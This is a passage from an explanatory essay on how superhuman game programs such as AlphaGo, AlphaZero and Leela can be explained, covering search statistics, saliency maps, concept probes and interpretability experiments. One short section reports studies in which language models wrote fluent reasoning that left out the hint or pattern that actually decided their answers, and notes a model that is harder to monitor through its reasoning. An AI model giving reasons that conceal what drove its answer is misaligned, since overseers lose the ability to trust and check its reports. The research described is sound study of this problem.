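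Silver's account on the Lex Fridman Podcast fits this. He recalls that Lee found a brilliant sequence AlphaGo had not predicted, after which its evaluation "tumbled" and it began to behave rather oddly. Before the match, the team had established that such episodes, which they called "delusions", would occur in about one game in five, so Silver predicted a 4–1 result. A delusion was a hole in AlphaGo's knowledge that persisted for tens of moves. From this rate, the team could estimate how many delusions to expect, but not which positions would cause them.

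A common explanation for the loss is that the policy network gave Lee's move such a low probability that the search had barely examined it. This may well explain why AlphaGo did not anticipate the move, but it cannot explain the next nine moves. After Lee played it, AlphaGo searched from the new position, so the probability of Lee's move no longer mattered. Either the value network misjudged the positions that followed, or the search kept missing important continuations, or both. Calling this failure a "delusion" does not identify what in the position caused it.

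AlphaGo's policy network rated the famous moves 37 and 78 about equally improbable. The search corrected the network's estimate for move 37 but failed to correct it for move 78, so the probability alone explains neither outcome.

In game five the developers made the opposite mistake. After AlphaGo's delusion in game four, they were convinced that it was misjudging the position again, and they realised only in the last few moves that its prediction of a win was correct. Silver concluded that designers have to trust a system once its judgement exceeds their own, but game four counts against that advice. AlphaGo's estimate showed it winning in both games, and the developers had no reasons behind the estimates that would have helped them tell which one was correct.

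### Win estimates, visit counts and principal variations

A program of this kind can provide three things as reasons for a move: its win estimate, the visit counts and the principal variation. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes game analysis as the main use of superhuman Go programs since AlphaGo. It also notes that several newer engines provide more information than AlphaGo did, such as KataGo, which forecasts score and ownership.

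The following figures are invented, but an engine might well report something similar for a position like the one before move 37.

| Move | Probability from the policy network | Visits | Win estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder hit | 0.0001 | 70,000 | 53% |
| Extension along the side | 0.40 | 25,000 | 51% |

Suppose a player asks why the program chose the shoulder hit and not the extension. The program always plays the most-visited move, so answering that the shoulder hit had more visits only restates the decision. It had more visits because its win estimate was higher. That estimate is an average of network values, and no record explains those values. The player therefore learns that the program rated the shoulder hit two percentage points higher, but not what the move gains on the board.

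The win estimate does explain one kind of move. AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. One of its creators explained that it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty points. Late in game two, its move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators took it for a blatant mistake. An Younggil suggested that such a slack-looking move might be better understood as "a declaration of victory". If the estimate for the slack move was higher than for the greedy one, the explanation is both contrastive and faithful, since the program does compare the two numbers. It works because people know what AlphaGo was rewarded for in training. It would not have helped with move 37, because nobody could see why that move should raise the chance of winning.

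A win estimate also reflects the network's uncertainty about the position. The mathematician Attila Egri-Nagy and the professional Go player Antti Törmänen, whose paper *The Game Is Not over Yet* Park quotes, point out that an omniscient network would output only 0, 50 or 100 per cent, because with perfect play on both sides every position is already won, drawn or lost. (Draws were impossible in the Lee match because White received 7.5 points for moving second.) On this view, any other percentage means that the network can't fully evaluate the position, so the 70 per cent at move 79 reflected the limits of AlphaGo's judgement as well as the state of the board.

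The principal variation comes closest to what a human teacher would offer, because it consists of moves. It is also easy to make contrastive. The player puts the extension on the board, lets the engine search from there, and compares the resulting line with the one for the shoulder hit. If the extension loses five stones eight moves later, the player can check this without knowing anything about neural networks. Comparing KataGo's ownership estimates for the two moves also helps, because it shows which part of the board one move secures and the other gives up.

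Often, however, both lines end in quiet positions, and the only visible difference is that the program rates one at 53 per cent and the other at 51. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen hold that some players can infer more from a principal variation than others. In their experience, it helps most when the player could have thought of the idea but missed a key later move that makes it work. More often, they write, the program's choice comes from a superior judgement of the whole board, "which is difficult to explain in human terms".

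Their view fits the fact that a principal variation contains the best reply at each turn and omits the replies that fail. A professional sees at a glance why the obvious reply fails, while a beginner has to play it out and run the engine again. The same line can therefore explain a move to a professional but not to a beginner.

The later moves in a long line also rest on very few simulations. Suppose that at every turn the most-visited reply receives 60 per cent of the visits. If the first move has 100,000 visits, about 600 simulations reach the position ten moves later, and only about four reach the position twenty moves later. The end of the line has hardly influenced the decision, but a reader who plays through it may well take the final position as the point of the plan. A single line may therefore be a misleading summary of the search, even though the full search tree is faithful.

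Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professionals were copying AlphaGo's unorthodox openings in tournaments soon after the match, although nobody fully understood how some of these led to victory. One example was an early invasion of the corner at the point where the third lines cross. The copied moves had not yet brought consistent wins, perhaps because players who did not understand them did not know how to continue when an opponent replied unexpectedly.

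People can evidently still learn good moves from a program that gives no reasons. Lanctot, in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, cites a 2023 paper which found that human players had improved thanks to the creative moves of superhuman programs. Silver says that players now regard the idea behind move 37 as reasonable, and chess grandmasters have studied ideas from AlphaZero's games.

People might also expect an explanation to let them predict what the system will do. Andrulis and colleagues report that a review of the field took this as its aim, and they object that it assumes an expert who can easily judge the right action. No such expert exists for a superhuman strategy. They argue that making move 37 predictable is far harder than any of the review's examples. They ask for explanations that would let an expert examine likely future states, change the situation and see what happens,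 and learn how uncertain the system is. Go engines already allow all of this to some extent by showing continuations, accepting any position and reporting a win estimate. Experience with move 37 suggests that an expert can have all these tools and still not know the reason for a move.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect a decision. To make one for a chess move, a researcher removes a piece from the board, has the program evaluate the legal moves again and measures how much the evaluations have changed. She repeats this for every piece except the kings, and colours each piece's square according to the size of the change. The method needs no access to the inside of the program.

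Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argue that earlier maps of this type mark too many pieces. If White loses the queen, every white move becomes worse, so the queen lights up even when it has nothing to do with the move in question. Removing some other piece may make a different move attractive, and that piece lights up too. Their own method, SARFA, first turns the program's evaluations Q of all legal moves into shares that add up to one:

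P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here s is the position and â the move that the program chose. If s′ is the position without a certain piece, the loss in the chosen move's share is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

A second quantity, D, measures how much the shares of the other moves have shifted relative to one another (it is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing has shifted). The saliency S of the piece combines the two:

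K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In an invented position with three legal moves, the chosen move has a share of 0.70 and the others have 0.20 and 0.10.

| Piece removed | Share of the chosen move | Effect on the other two moves | D | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight that supports the move | falls to 0.30 | none relative to each other | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Queen | stays at 0.70 | none relative to each other | 0 | 1 | 0 |
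| Unrelated pawn | falls to 0.30 | the weakest becomes the best move | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The queen disappears from the map, as it should. The pawn's score is not much lower than the knight's, even though the pawn is irrelevant to the chosen move and matters only because removing it improves another move. In this case, the formula reduces the second kind of error but does not eliminate it.

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people by giving fifteen chess puzzles to forty players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

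| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues (2018) | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues (2018) | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, but much worse with the two older kinds than with no map, so the bad explanations did harm. The paper's text describes the maps by Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but its figures put them last.

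The study measured how well the maps work as hints. A map that marks the pieces involved in the winning move will help a player find that move, but a coach who had never seen the program could draw such a map. In another test, Puri and colleagues compared their maps with the pieces that three strong players had marked as important in 100 puzzles. This test rewards agreement with human experts, so a faithful map would do badly if the program chose the right move for a reason that no human would think of.

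The chess study by Puri and colleagues also used a program without a neural network, Stockfish 10, whose evaluation was still written by hand. They applied SARFA to a learned Go program, MiniGo, only in an illustrative example, where SARFA marked a group of four white stones and the black stones that might help to capture them. They acknowledge that the method cannot mark empty points, because it only removes pieces. This is a serious limitation in Go, where a move often depends on open space. SARFA also tests pieces one at a time, so it can miss a piece that matters only in combination with another.

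In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to refute, such as the claim that a program had "misunderstood" a diver in a video game as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses on networks that had learned to play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known story, trained programs learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. The saliency map does light up at the tunnel. If the network recognised tunnels wherever they appeared, the bright spot should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene. Instead, its brightness varied with the tunnel's location, so the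 map was no evidence that the program had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

The other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the program used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or setting it to random numbers. The program earned less reward, to differing degrees, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. The program evidently depended on the score, but the saliency map did not show when its behaviour would change. Measurements also showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although closer enemies had seemed more salient. Moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

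Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Part of their criticism applies less to board games. Blurring part of a video game's screen creates an image the game would never produce, but removing one piece from a chess position usually leaves a legal position. However, removing a queen changes the material balance, the safety of both kings and much else, so the result does not show which change affected the move. In chess, too, to test whether a bishop move depended on a knight's protection, a researcher would have to protect the bishop with a different piece and see whether the program still makes the move.

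Later work has made the maps easier to check. In 2022 Tobias Huber, Benedikt Limmer and Elisabeth André compared five methods on Atari programs and found that one popular method's maps barely changed when they randomised the weights of the network's last layer. The network uses those weights to choose its action, so a map that doesn't depend on them cannot explain the choice. They fixed the method by focusing it on a particular action, which supports the basic idea behind SARFA. They also found that explaining the choice of an action requires different maps from explaining the estimated value of a position. Even a map that passes such checks shows only which inputs matter, not how the network uses them.

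### Search trees and written reasons

Language models can now give reasons for their actions in ordinary English, which neither a search tree nor a saliency map does. Dharna and colleagues hope this will help people learn from superhuman systems. A model that plays or analyses Go might write that the shoulder hit builds influence in the centre and reduces White's side, and any club player would understand it.

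A sentence that explains a move may not be faithful to what produced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but they show that fluent reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, meaning that people can detect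 less about its behaviour from its written reasoning.

Every simulation in a search tree was actually run, and the visit counts that decide the move are totals of those simulations. If a researcher forbids one of the opponent's replies and runs the search again, the new counts show how much the choice depended on that reply. If she deletes a sentence from a language model's written reasoning, however, the answer may stay the same, which is reason to doubt that the sentence contributed to it.

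AlphaGo's search tree is hard to use as an explanation because each branch ends in an unexplained evaluation. A written explanation can go further and discuss influence, territory and weak groups, but nobody can check that part against the search record. A reader who wants to know why AlphaGo valued the positions after move 37 as it did could get a true but incomplete account, or one that sounds complete but may be invented.

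The two can be combined if someone tests the written explanations. If a model writes that the shoulder hit works because of a black group on the left, a researcher can weaken that group, run the search again and see whether the program still chooses the move. If it does, the group was not the reason. Otherwise the explanation has passed one test, though altering the stones may also have changed other things about the position.

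## Human concepts inside the network

Chess players explain moves with concepts such as king safety, pins and threats. An explanation in these terms can accurately describe why AlphaZero chose a move only if its network computes something that corresponds to them. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for more than a hundred such concepts in AlphaZero's chess network (preprint 2021, revised journal version 2022).

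They define a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. Their simplest example is the bishop pair:

c(z⁰) = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

Here z⁰ is the position as the network receives it. Other concepts take a range of values, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or Stockfish's score for how freely the pieces can move. With this definition, a computer can calculate a concept's value for any number of positions. But the study covers only ideas that somebody has already programmed, and the programmed version may be cruder than the idea. McGrath and colleagues accept that no grandmaster's judgement of a position is the same as Stockfish's.

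### How a probe reads a concept

A linear probe predicts a concept's value by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the products:

g(z) = w·z + b

In this formula z stands for the 16,384 activations at the end of a block, w for the probe's weights and b for a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

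average of (g(z) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

Training minimises the sum of the probe's prediction error and a penalty, which is the total absolute size of the probe's weights multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty pushes most of these weights to zero, so the probe is sparse and can use only a small part of the activations. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed throughout. McGrath and colleagues kept the probes this simple because a large neural network could learn to detect pins from a plain diagram of the board, so its success on AlphaZero's activations would reveal little about AlphaZero.

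McGrath and colleagues took the positions from 100,000 human games picked at random from the ChessBase archive. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions and tested most of them on a further 30,000. The concepts were the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 others that the team programmed, including forks, pins, open files and many features of pawn structure. The team saved copies of the network during AlphaZero's million training steps, then trained a new probe for each combination of concept, block and copy. Because the positions stayed the same, changes in AlphaZero's style of play could not affect the scores. However, the results describe the network's activations in positions from human games, which may differ from those in AlphaZero's own games.

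For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

Suppose a concept has the values 2, 0, −1 and −1 in four positions, and the probe predicts 1, 0.5, −1.5 and −1. The probe's squared errors add up to 1.5. Guessing the average, 0, every time would give squared errors that add up to 6, so r² is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. The probe's typical error is half that of always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is 0 at 50 per cent accuracy and 1 at 100 per cent.

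A probe can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with AlphaZero's training. For example, a probe given only the raw board can detect the bishop pair almost every time by counting bishops, since a side has two bishops on the same colour only if a pawn has been promoted to a bishop, which is rare. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran every probe on the network's raw input as well. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, in case a probe with thousands of activations as input could fit anything, and these scored zero everywhere. As another baseline, they used the network from before training, because even random weights mix the inputs in thousands of ways, some of which may happen to help a probe.

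The team plotted the scores for each concept on a grid, with the network's blocks on one axis and the training steps on the other. These "what–when–where plots" show when in training and how deep in the network each concept becomes readable.

### What AlphaZero's network contains

Many human concepts can be read from AlphaZero's trained network, although it was trained without human games. The preprint gives a figure for Stockfish's total score and describes most of the other concepts through plots.

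| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Whether the side to move can capture the queen | High accuracy |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | High accuracy, still rising in the later blocks |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Lower accuracy, with a peak in the early blocks and then a steep fall |
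| Stockfish's score for material | Harder to read from the later blocks after 100,000 steps |
| Pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Low accuracy even at its best |

In the trained network, the score typically climbs over the first ten blocks and then levels off. During training, the score for many concepts stays low until about 32,000 steps and then rises quickly. AlphaZero's opening play changed in the same period. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total probability the network gave to four standard replies to White's king's pawn opening rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

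McGrath and colleagues infer from the levelling off that the second half of the network either selects moves or computes features that their list does not include. They also split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later blocks. So there is good evidence for human concepts in the early part of the network, but little in the part closest to the choice of move.

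The team looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all twelve of these where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search always follows a series of captures to the end before evaluating. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the next capture. In these cases, the imperfect r² reflects a difference between the two programs rather than a failure to read the network.

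McGrath and colleagues also asked how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's value estimate v. They predicted it directly from the concept values:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for the position, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the list contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights came close to the piece values taught to beginners after about 128,000 training steps. The team then used six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material was the main predictor early in training. King safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps, which is also when many concepts became readable. In the preprint, Stockfish's term for space becomes important late, but in the journal version it is among the first two terms to matter, at 2,000 steps. Material comes before king safety in both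 versions.

Kramnik reached a similar account by studying games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he saw the other results. In his view, the copy from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it evaluated material wrongly, and the copy from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 mainly because it handled king safety better. The probes examine only activations, so his judgement is valuable as evidence about how the copies played.

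### From readable to used

McGrath and colleagues write that their method measures correlation between concepts and activations and "not causation in any forms". They therefore do not conclude that AlphaZero moves its king to safety because its network contains a concept of king safety.

The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the concept. In human games, for instance, a king that has castled is usually safer than one that hasn't. A probe for king safety could therefore score well by detecting from the activations whether the king has castled. Testing it on new positions wouldn't expose the mistake, because castling and safety are correlated there too.

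A low score doesn't prove that a concept is absent, either. McGrath and colleagues imagine one activation for each square, which is high when the opponent's queen can be captured there. The penalty on the probe's weights may make it use only the few squares where queens are captured most often, so it misses captures elsewhere even though the network contains all the information. They suspect that pawn concepts score badly for a similar reason, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. There is also no particular r² at which a concept counts as present.

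Researchers can test whether a concept affects the network's choice of move by changing the concept and seeing whether the move changes. Changing it on the board is difficult because chess concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen shields its king from an enemy rook, moving the queen out of the rook's reach puts the king in check. Researchers can instead alter the network's activations, but this may create a combination of activations that never occurs in real positions, and the output may then be meaningless.

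Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried altering the activations. They used puzzles grouped by strategic theme, such as vacating a square for another piece, with 100 puzzles for each theme. For each theme they found a vector v that represents it in AlphaZero's activations, and then replaced the activations z with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the activations move towards the theme, and β, for which 0.01 worked best, scales the added vector. After the change, the network's preferred move could solve more of the theme's puzzles. This is better evidence than a probe score because it shows that the direction affects the choice of move. However, the formula also shrinks the original activations, which could itself affect the choice. The more accurate vectors produced larger gains, which suggests that the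 concept contributed, although accurate and inaccurate vectors belonged to different themes. The experiment shows the effect of artificially strengthening a concept, but not how much the unaltered network relies on that concept in an ordinary game.

In 2022 Charles Lovering, Jessica Forde and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They probed the program for known patterns and also tested whether it acted on them. They found that the tree search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. This fits the way such programs train, since the network learns to imitate the results of the search. They also found short-term concepts about the end of the game mainly in the last layers and long-term ones in the middle layers.

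In 2022, Nicholas Tomlin, Andre He and Dan Klein collected 10,000 Go games with human comments and trained linear probes to predict whether a commentator would use a term such as "atari", which means that a group is one move from capture. The probes worked both on a network trained to imitate humans and on one trained by reinforcement learning, and they worked best in the later layers. Concepts taken from comments are closer to ordinary speech than Stockfish functions are, but they add noise because commentators don't mention everything they see.

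Knowing which concepts a network contains may not explain why it chooses a particular move. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero a second time, the concepts developed in much the same way, but the choice of opening moves varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black's two main third moves are a knight move and a pawn move that experts consider about equally good. Two runs gave the knight move 93 and 89 per cent and the pawn move 5 per cent or less. Two other runs gave the pawn move 89 and 86 per cent and the knight move 8 per cent or less. A list of the concepts common to all these networks would not explain why one of them favours the knight move and another the pawn move.

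### Concepts that people may lack

Schut and colleagues mainly wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not, and to teach them to grandmasters. They give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of such a concept. A journal version of their work appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions is something that AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary. In each position they ran the search and compared the line it preferred with lines it had rated lower. They assumed that the preferred line contains more of some concept, for example more active pieces, and that a single direction in the activations represents this concept. To find the direction,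 they solved a convex optimisation problem, a type of problem for which a computer can reliably find the best solution:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activations after t moves of the preferred line, zₜ⁻ is the activations after t moves of a worse line, and v is the concept vector. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps the vector sparse. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so the calculation needs some margin between the two sides. For a plan meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

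To check the method, they applied it to concepts people already know and counted how often the inequality held in new positions. A random vector would satisfy the inequality about half the time. In the last block before the outputs, the vectors satisfied it in 99 per cent of cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for strategic themes and 76 per cent for Stockfish's terms.

The optimisation produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply to just one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only those that could be taught to another network. For each concept they collected prototypes, positions in which the search's preferred line satisfies the same inequality. The student was an early copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of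 the prototypes and tested it on others. Training the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games also helped, but significantly less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through the network, then counted the independent directions in the activations. In the last block before the outputs, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the raw input the human games had slightly more, 730 against 728, so a greater variety of positions does not explain the difference. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set of games, and kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions always did better. This removed another 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of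 every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

The novelty filter makes it more likely that a concept is new to humans, but only people can judge whether it is. The filter compares concepts with the positions grandmasters reach in their games, and grandmasters may understand ideas they rarely play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty to humans is partly subjective and chose a measurable substitute.

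### Teaching four grandmasters

The four people who tried to learn the concepts were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores were reported without the players' names.

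| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. That is a large gain for people who have spent their lives on chess. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, but stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the ten scores that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would still have risen about one time in eighteen.

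Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but their standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Because players solve a whole number of puzzles, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies.

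A larger problem is that all four players had the same kind of training, so there was no control group. They may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero often plays quiet moves and long-term sacrifices, and started looking for those. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that top players look for unusual ideas anyway. But when they taught a network, they also tested the effect of training on unrelated positions, and the student did improve somewhat. They could have made a similar comparison with the grandmasters by testing each one on some concepts that only the others had studied. They also assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which is fair on average, but with twelve puzzles in a test, one set can easily be harder than the other.

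Whether a player chose AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of whether they understood it. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Others may have found the right move for a different reason. Schut and colleagues fairly describe the study as a proof of concept. It shows that very strong players can choose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying 12 or 16 examples, but it does not establish that the vector v describes what they learned.

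One of the concepts shows how hard such knowledge is to put into words. In one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sends the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, and retreats it to the grandmaster's square only after Black has advanced a pawn to attack it. The pawn move weakens Black's king, though the detour seems to achieve nothing. In one continuation White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and get the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero advances a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called an idea in the second puzzle "not natural".

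Each of these plans makes sense once someone has played through it, but it is much less clear what they have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's pieces while exploiting tactical weaknesses and restricting the opponent, and warn that this description may not capture it fully. The concept also had statistical links to the known concepts of space and recapturing pieces. The players gained a few good examples and perhaps a skill, but nobody learned a rule they could state.

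The method did not always work even in this sense. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before any teaching, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans rank factors such as material and king safety differently from AlphaZero, and that this concept might take more examples to learn.

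### Features without labels

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without requiring anyone to name them first. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. Here the input is a list of activations h from the network under study:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The first line turns the activations into a list of features f, and the second rebuilds the activations from them. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, which rewards an accurate copy and penalises using many features at once. If the network stores more features than it has activations, as in superposition, a long list f of mostly zeros may separate them. *Position* (2025), which recommends the technique for discovering unknown concepts, notes that a feature often captures a single idea. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and tries to say what they share.

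*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Leela Chess Zero and combined them with Schut and colleagues' comparison of good and bad lines. The autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position from either the preferred line or a worse one. Training sorts the features into two groups by pushing the common features to be the same for both lines and penalising any differentiating feature that is active in both. The differentiating features should then represent what distinguishes one plan from the other.

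Poupart found a feature that seems to respond to the safety of pieces and another that seems to respond to threats by rooks, but describes these examples as cherry-picked. As a broader check, Poupart trained a probe to tell from the features whether a position came from the preferred line or a worse one. The probe scored 0.57 with the differentiating features, 0.54 with the common ones and 0.58 with both, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing between two equally common classes gives about 0.5. (Poupart writes that the common features did better, which contradicts these figures.) The autoencoder had therefore captured little of what distinguishes a good plan from a bad one, even though a person could name some of its features.

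A plausible name for a feature is weak evidence of what the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in language models, features from an untrained network can score as well as those from a trained one. A high score therefore does not show that the features reflect anything the network learned. McGrath and colleagues guarded against this by including an untrained copy of AlphaZero in every plot. Researchers could do the same for Leela by training the autoencoder on a copy with random weights and checking whether features for piece safety and rook threats also appear there.

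More recent work on chess networks uses a related tool, the transcoder. An autoencoder copies the activations at one point in a network, while a transcoder learns to imitate the calculation between two points, again with few active features. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that transcoders spanning several layers have revealed tactical concepts in a transformer trained on chess. Because a transcoder stands in for part of the calculation, researchers can follow which features contribute to which others and begin to study how the network gets from a concept to a move.

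## Reverse-engineering the algorithm a network has learned

Even a complete list of the concepts in a network would not show how the network uses them. Suppose one pocket calculator looks up products in a stored multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12, while another multiplies the numbers. Both give 56 for 7 × 8, and someone who looked inside either one would find a 7, an 8 and a 56, but only the second can answer 13 × 17. Similarly, a chess network could rate a knight sacrifice highly because it has calculated that mate follows, or because sacrifices near the king usually succeeded in similar training positions. A probe that detects the threat of mate does not show which method the network uses, and the two methods may give different ratings in an unusual position.

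Researchers call the study of such procedures mechanistic interpretability. In a typical experiment, they alter something inside the network and measure the effect on the output. Some of the most detailed results on game-playing networks concern Leela's policy network and small networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. The studies of Leela mostly leave out the Monte Carlo tree search that normally guides its play, and test whether the network itself has learned look-ahead, meaning computation that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one.

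### Three experiments on one chess puzzle

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) illustrate their methods with a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Each side's move counts separately, so the rook move is the third move of the principal variation. A player who doesn't see the rook move will think the knight move simply loses a knight.

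Leela's network is a transformer that keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. In each layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, called attention entries, one for every pair of squares. Each entry sets how much information the first square takes from the second. A feed-forward part then processes each square separately. After the last layer, the network scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

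Activation patching tests whether the activations on a particular square affect the network's choice of move. The researcher first runs the network on the puzzle and notes the probability of the knight move. She then changes the position slightly, in this case on h6, so that the knight move no longer works, and saves the activations this altered position produces. She then reruns the original puzzle, but after a chosen layer she replaces the activations on one square with the saved ones and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the knight move loses most of its probability, that square held information the network needed. In this puzzle, the altered square h6 matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The effect on h4 is interesting because the rook would reach that square only on the third move.

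Ablation removes a part of the network instead of replacing its activations. The researcher can set a whole attention head's output to zero, or just one of its entries. Here she might zero the entry that carries information from h4 to g6. If the knight move then becomes less likely, the network had used this path to bring information about the rook's future square to the knight's landing square. Setting a number to zero can also disturb a network in ways unrelated to the question, so she compares the result with the effect of removing other entries.

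The logit lens shows what the network would have played if its later layers had contributed nothing. (A logit is a move's raw score, before the network turns the scores into probabilities.) The researcher takes the activations of all 64 squares after, say, layer 9, passes them straight to the policy output and reads off the move with the highest probability. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts the method to Leela, whose layers rescale the activations in a way that the original method cannot handle. The paper applies it to a similar puzzle, a mate in two that also begins with a knight sacrifice. Before the first layer, queen moves rank highest. Captures rank highest after the early layers, checks after layer 9, and a quiet rook move after layer 12. All of these lose, and the winning sacrifice ranks highest only in the final output.

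### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

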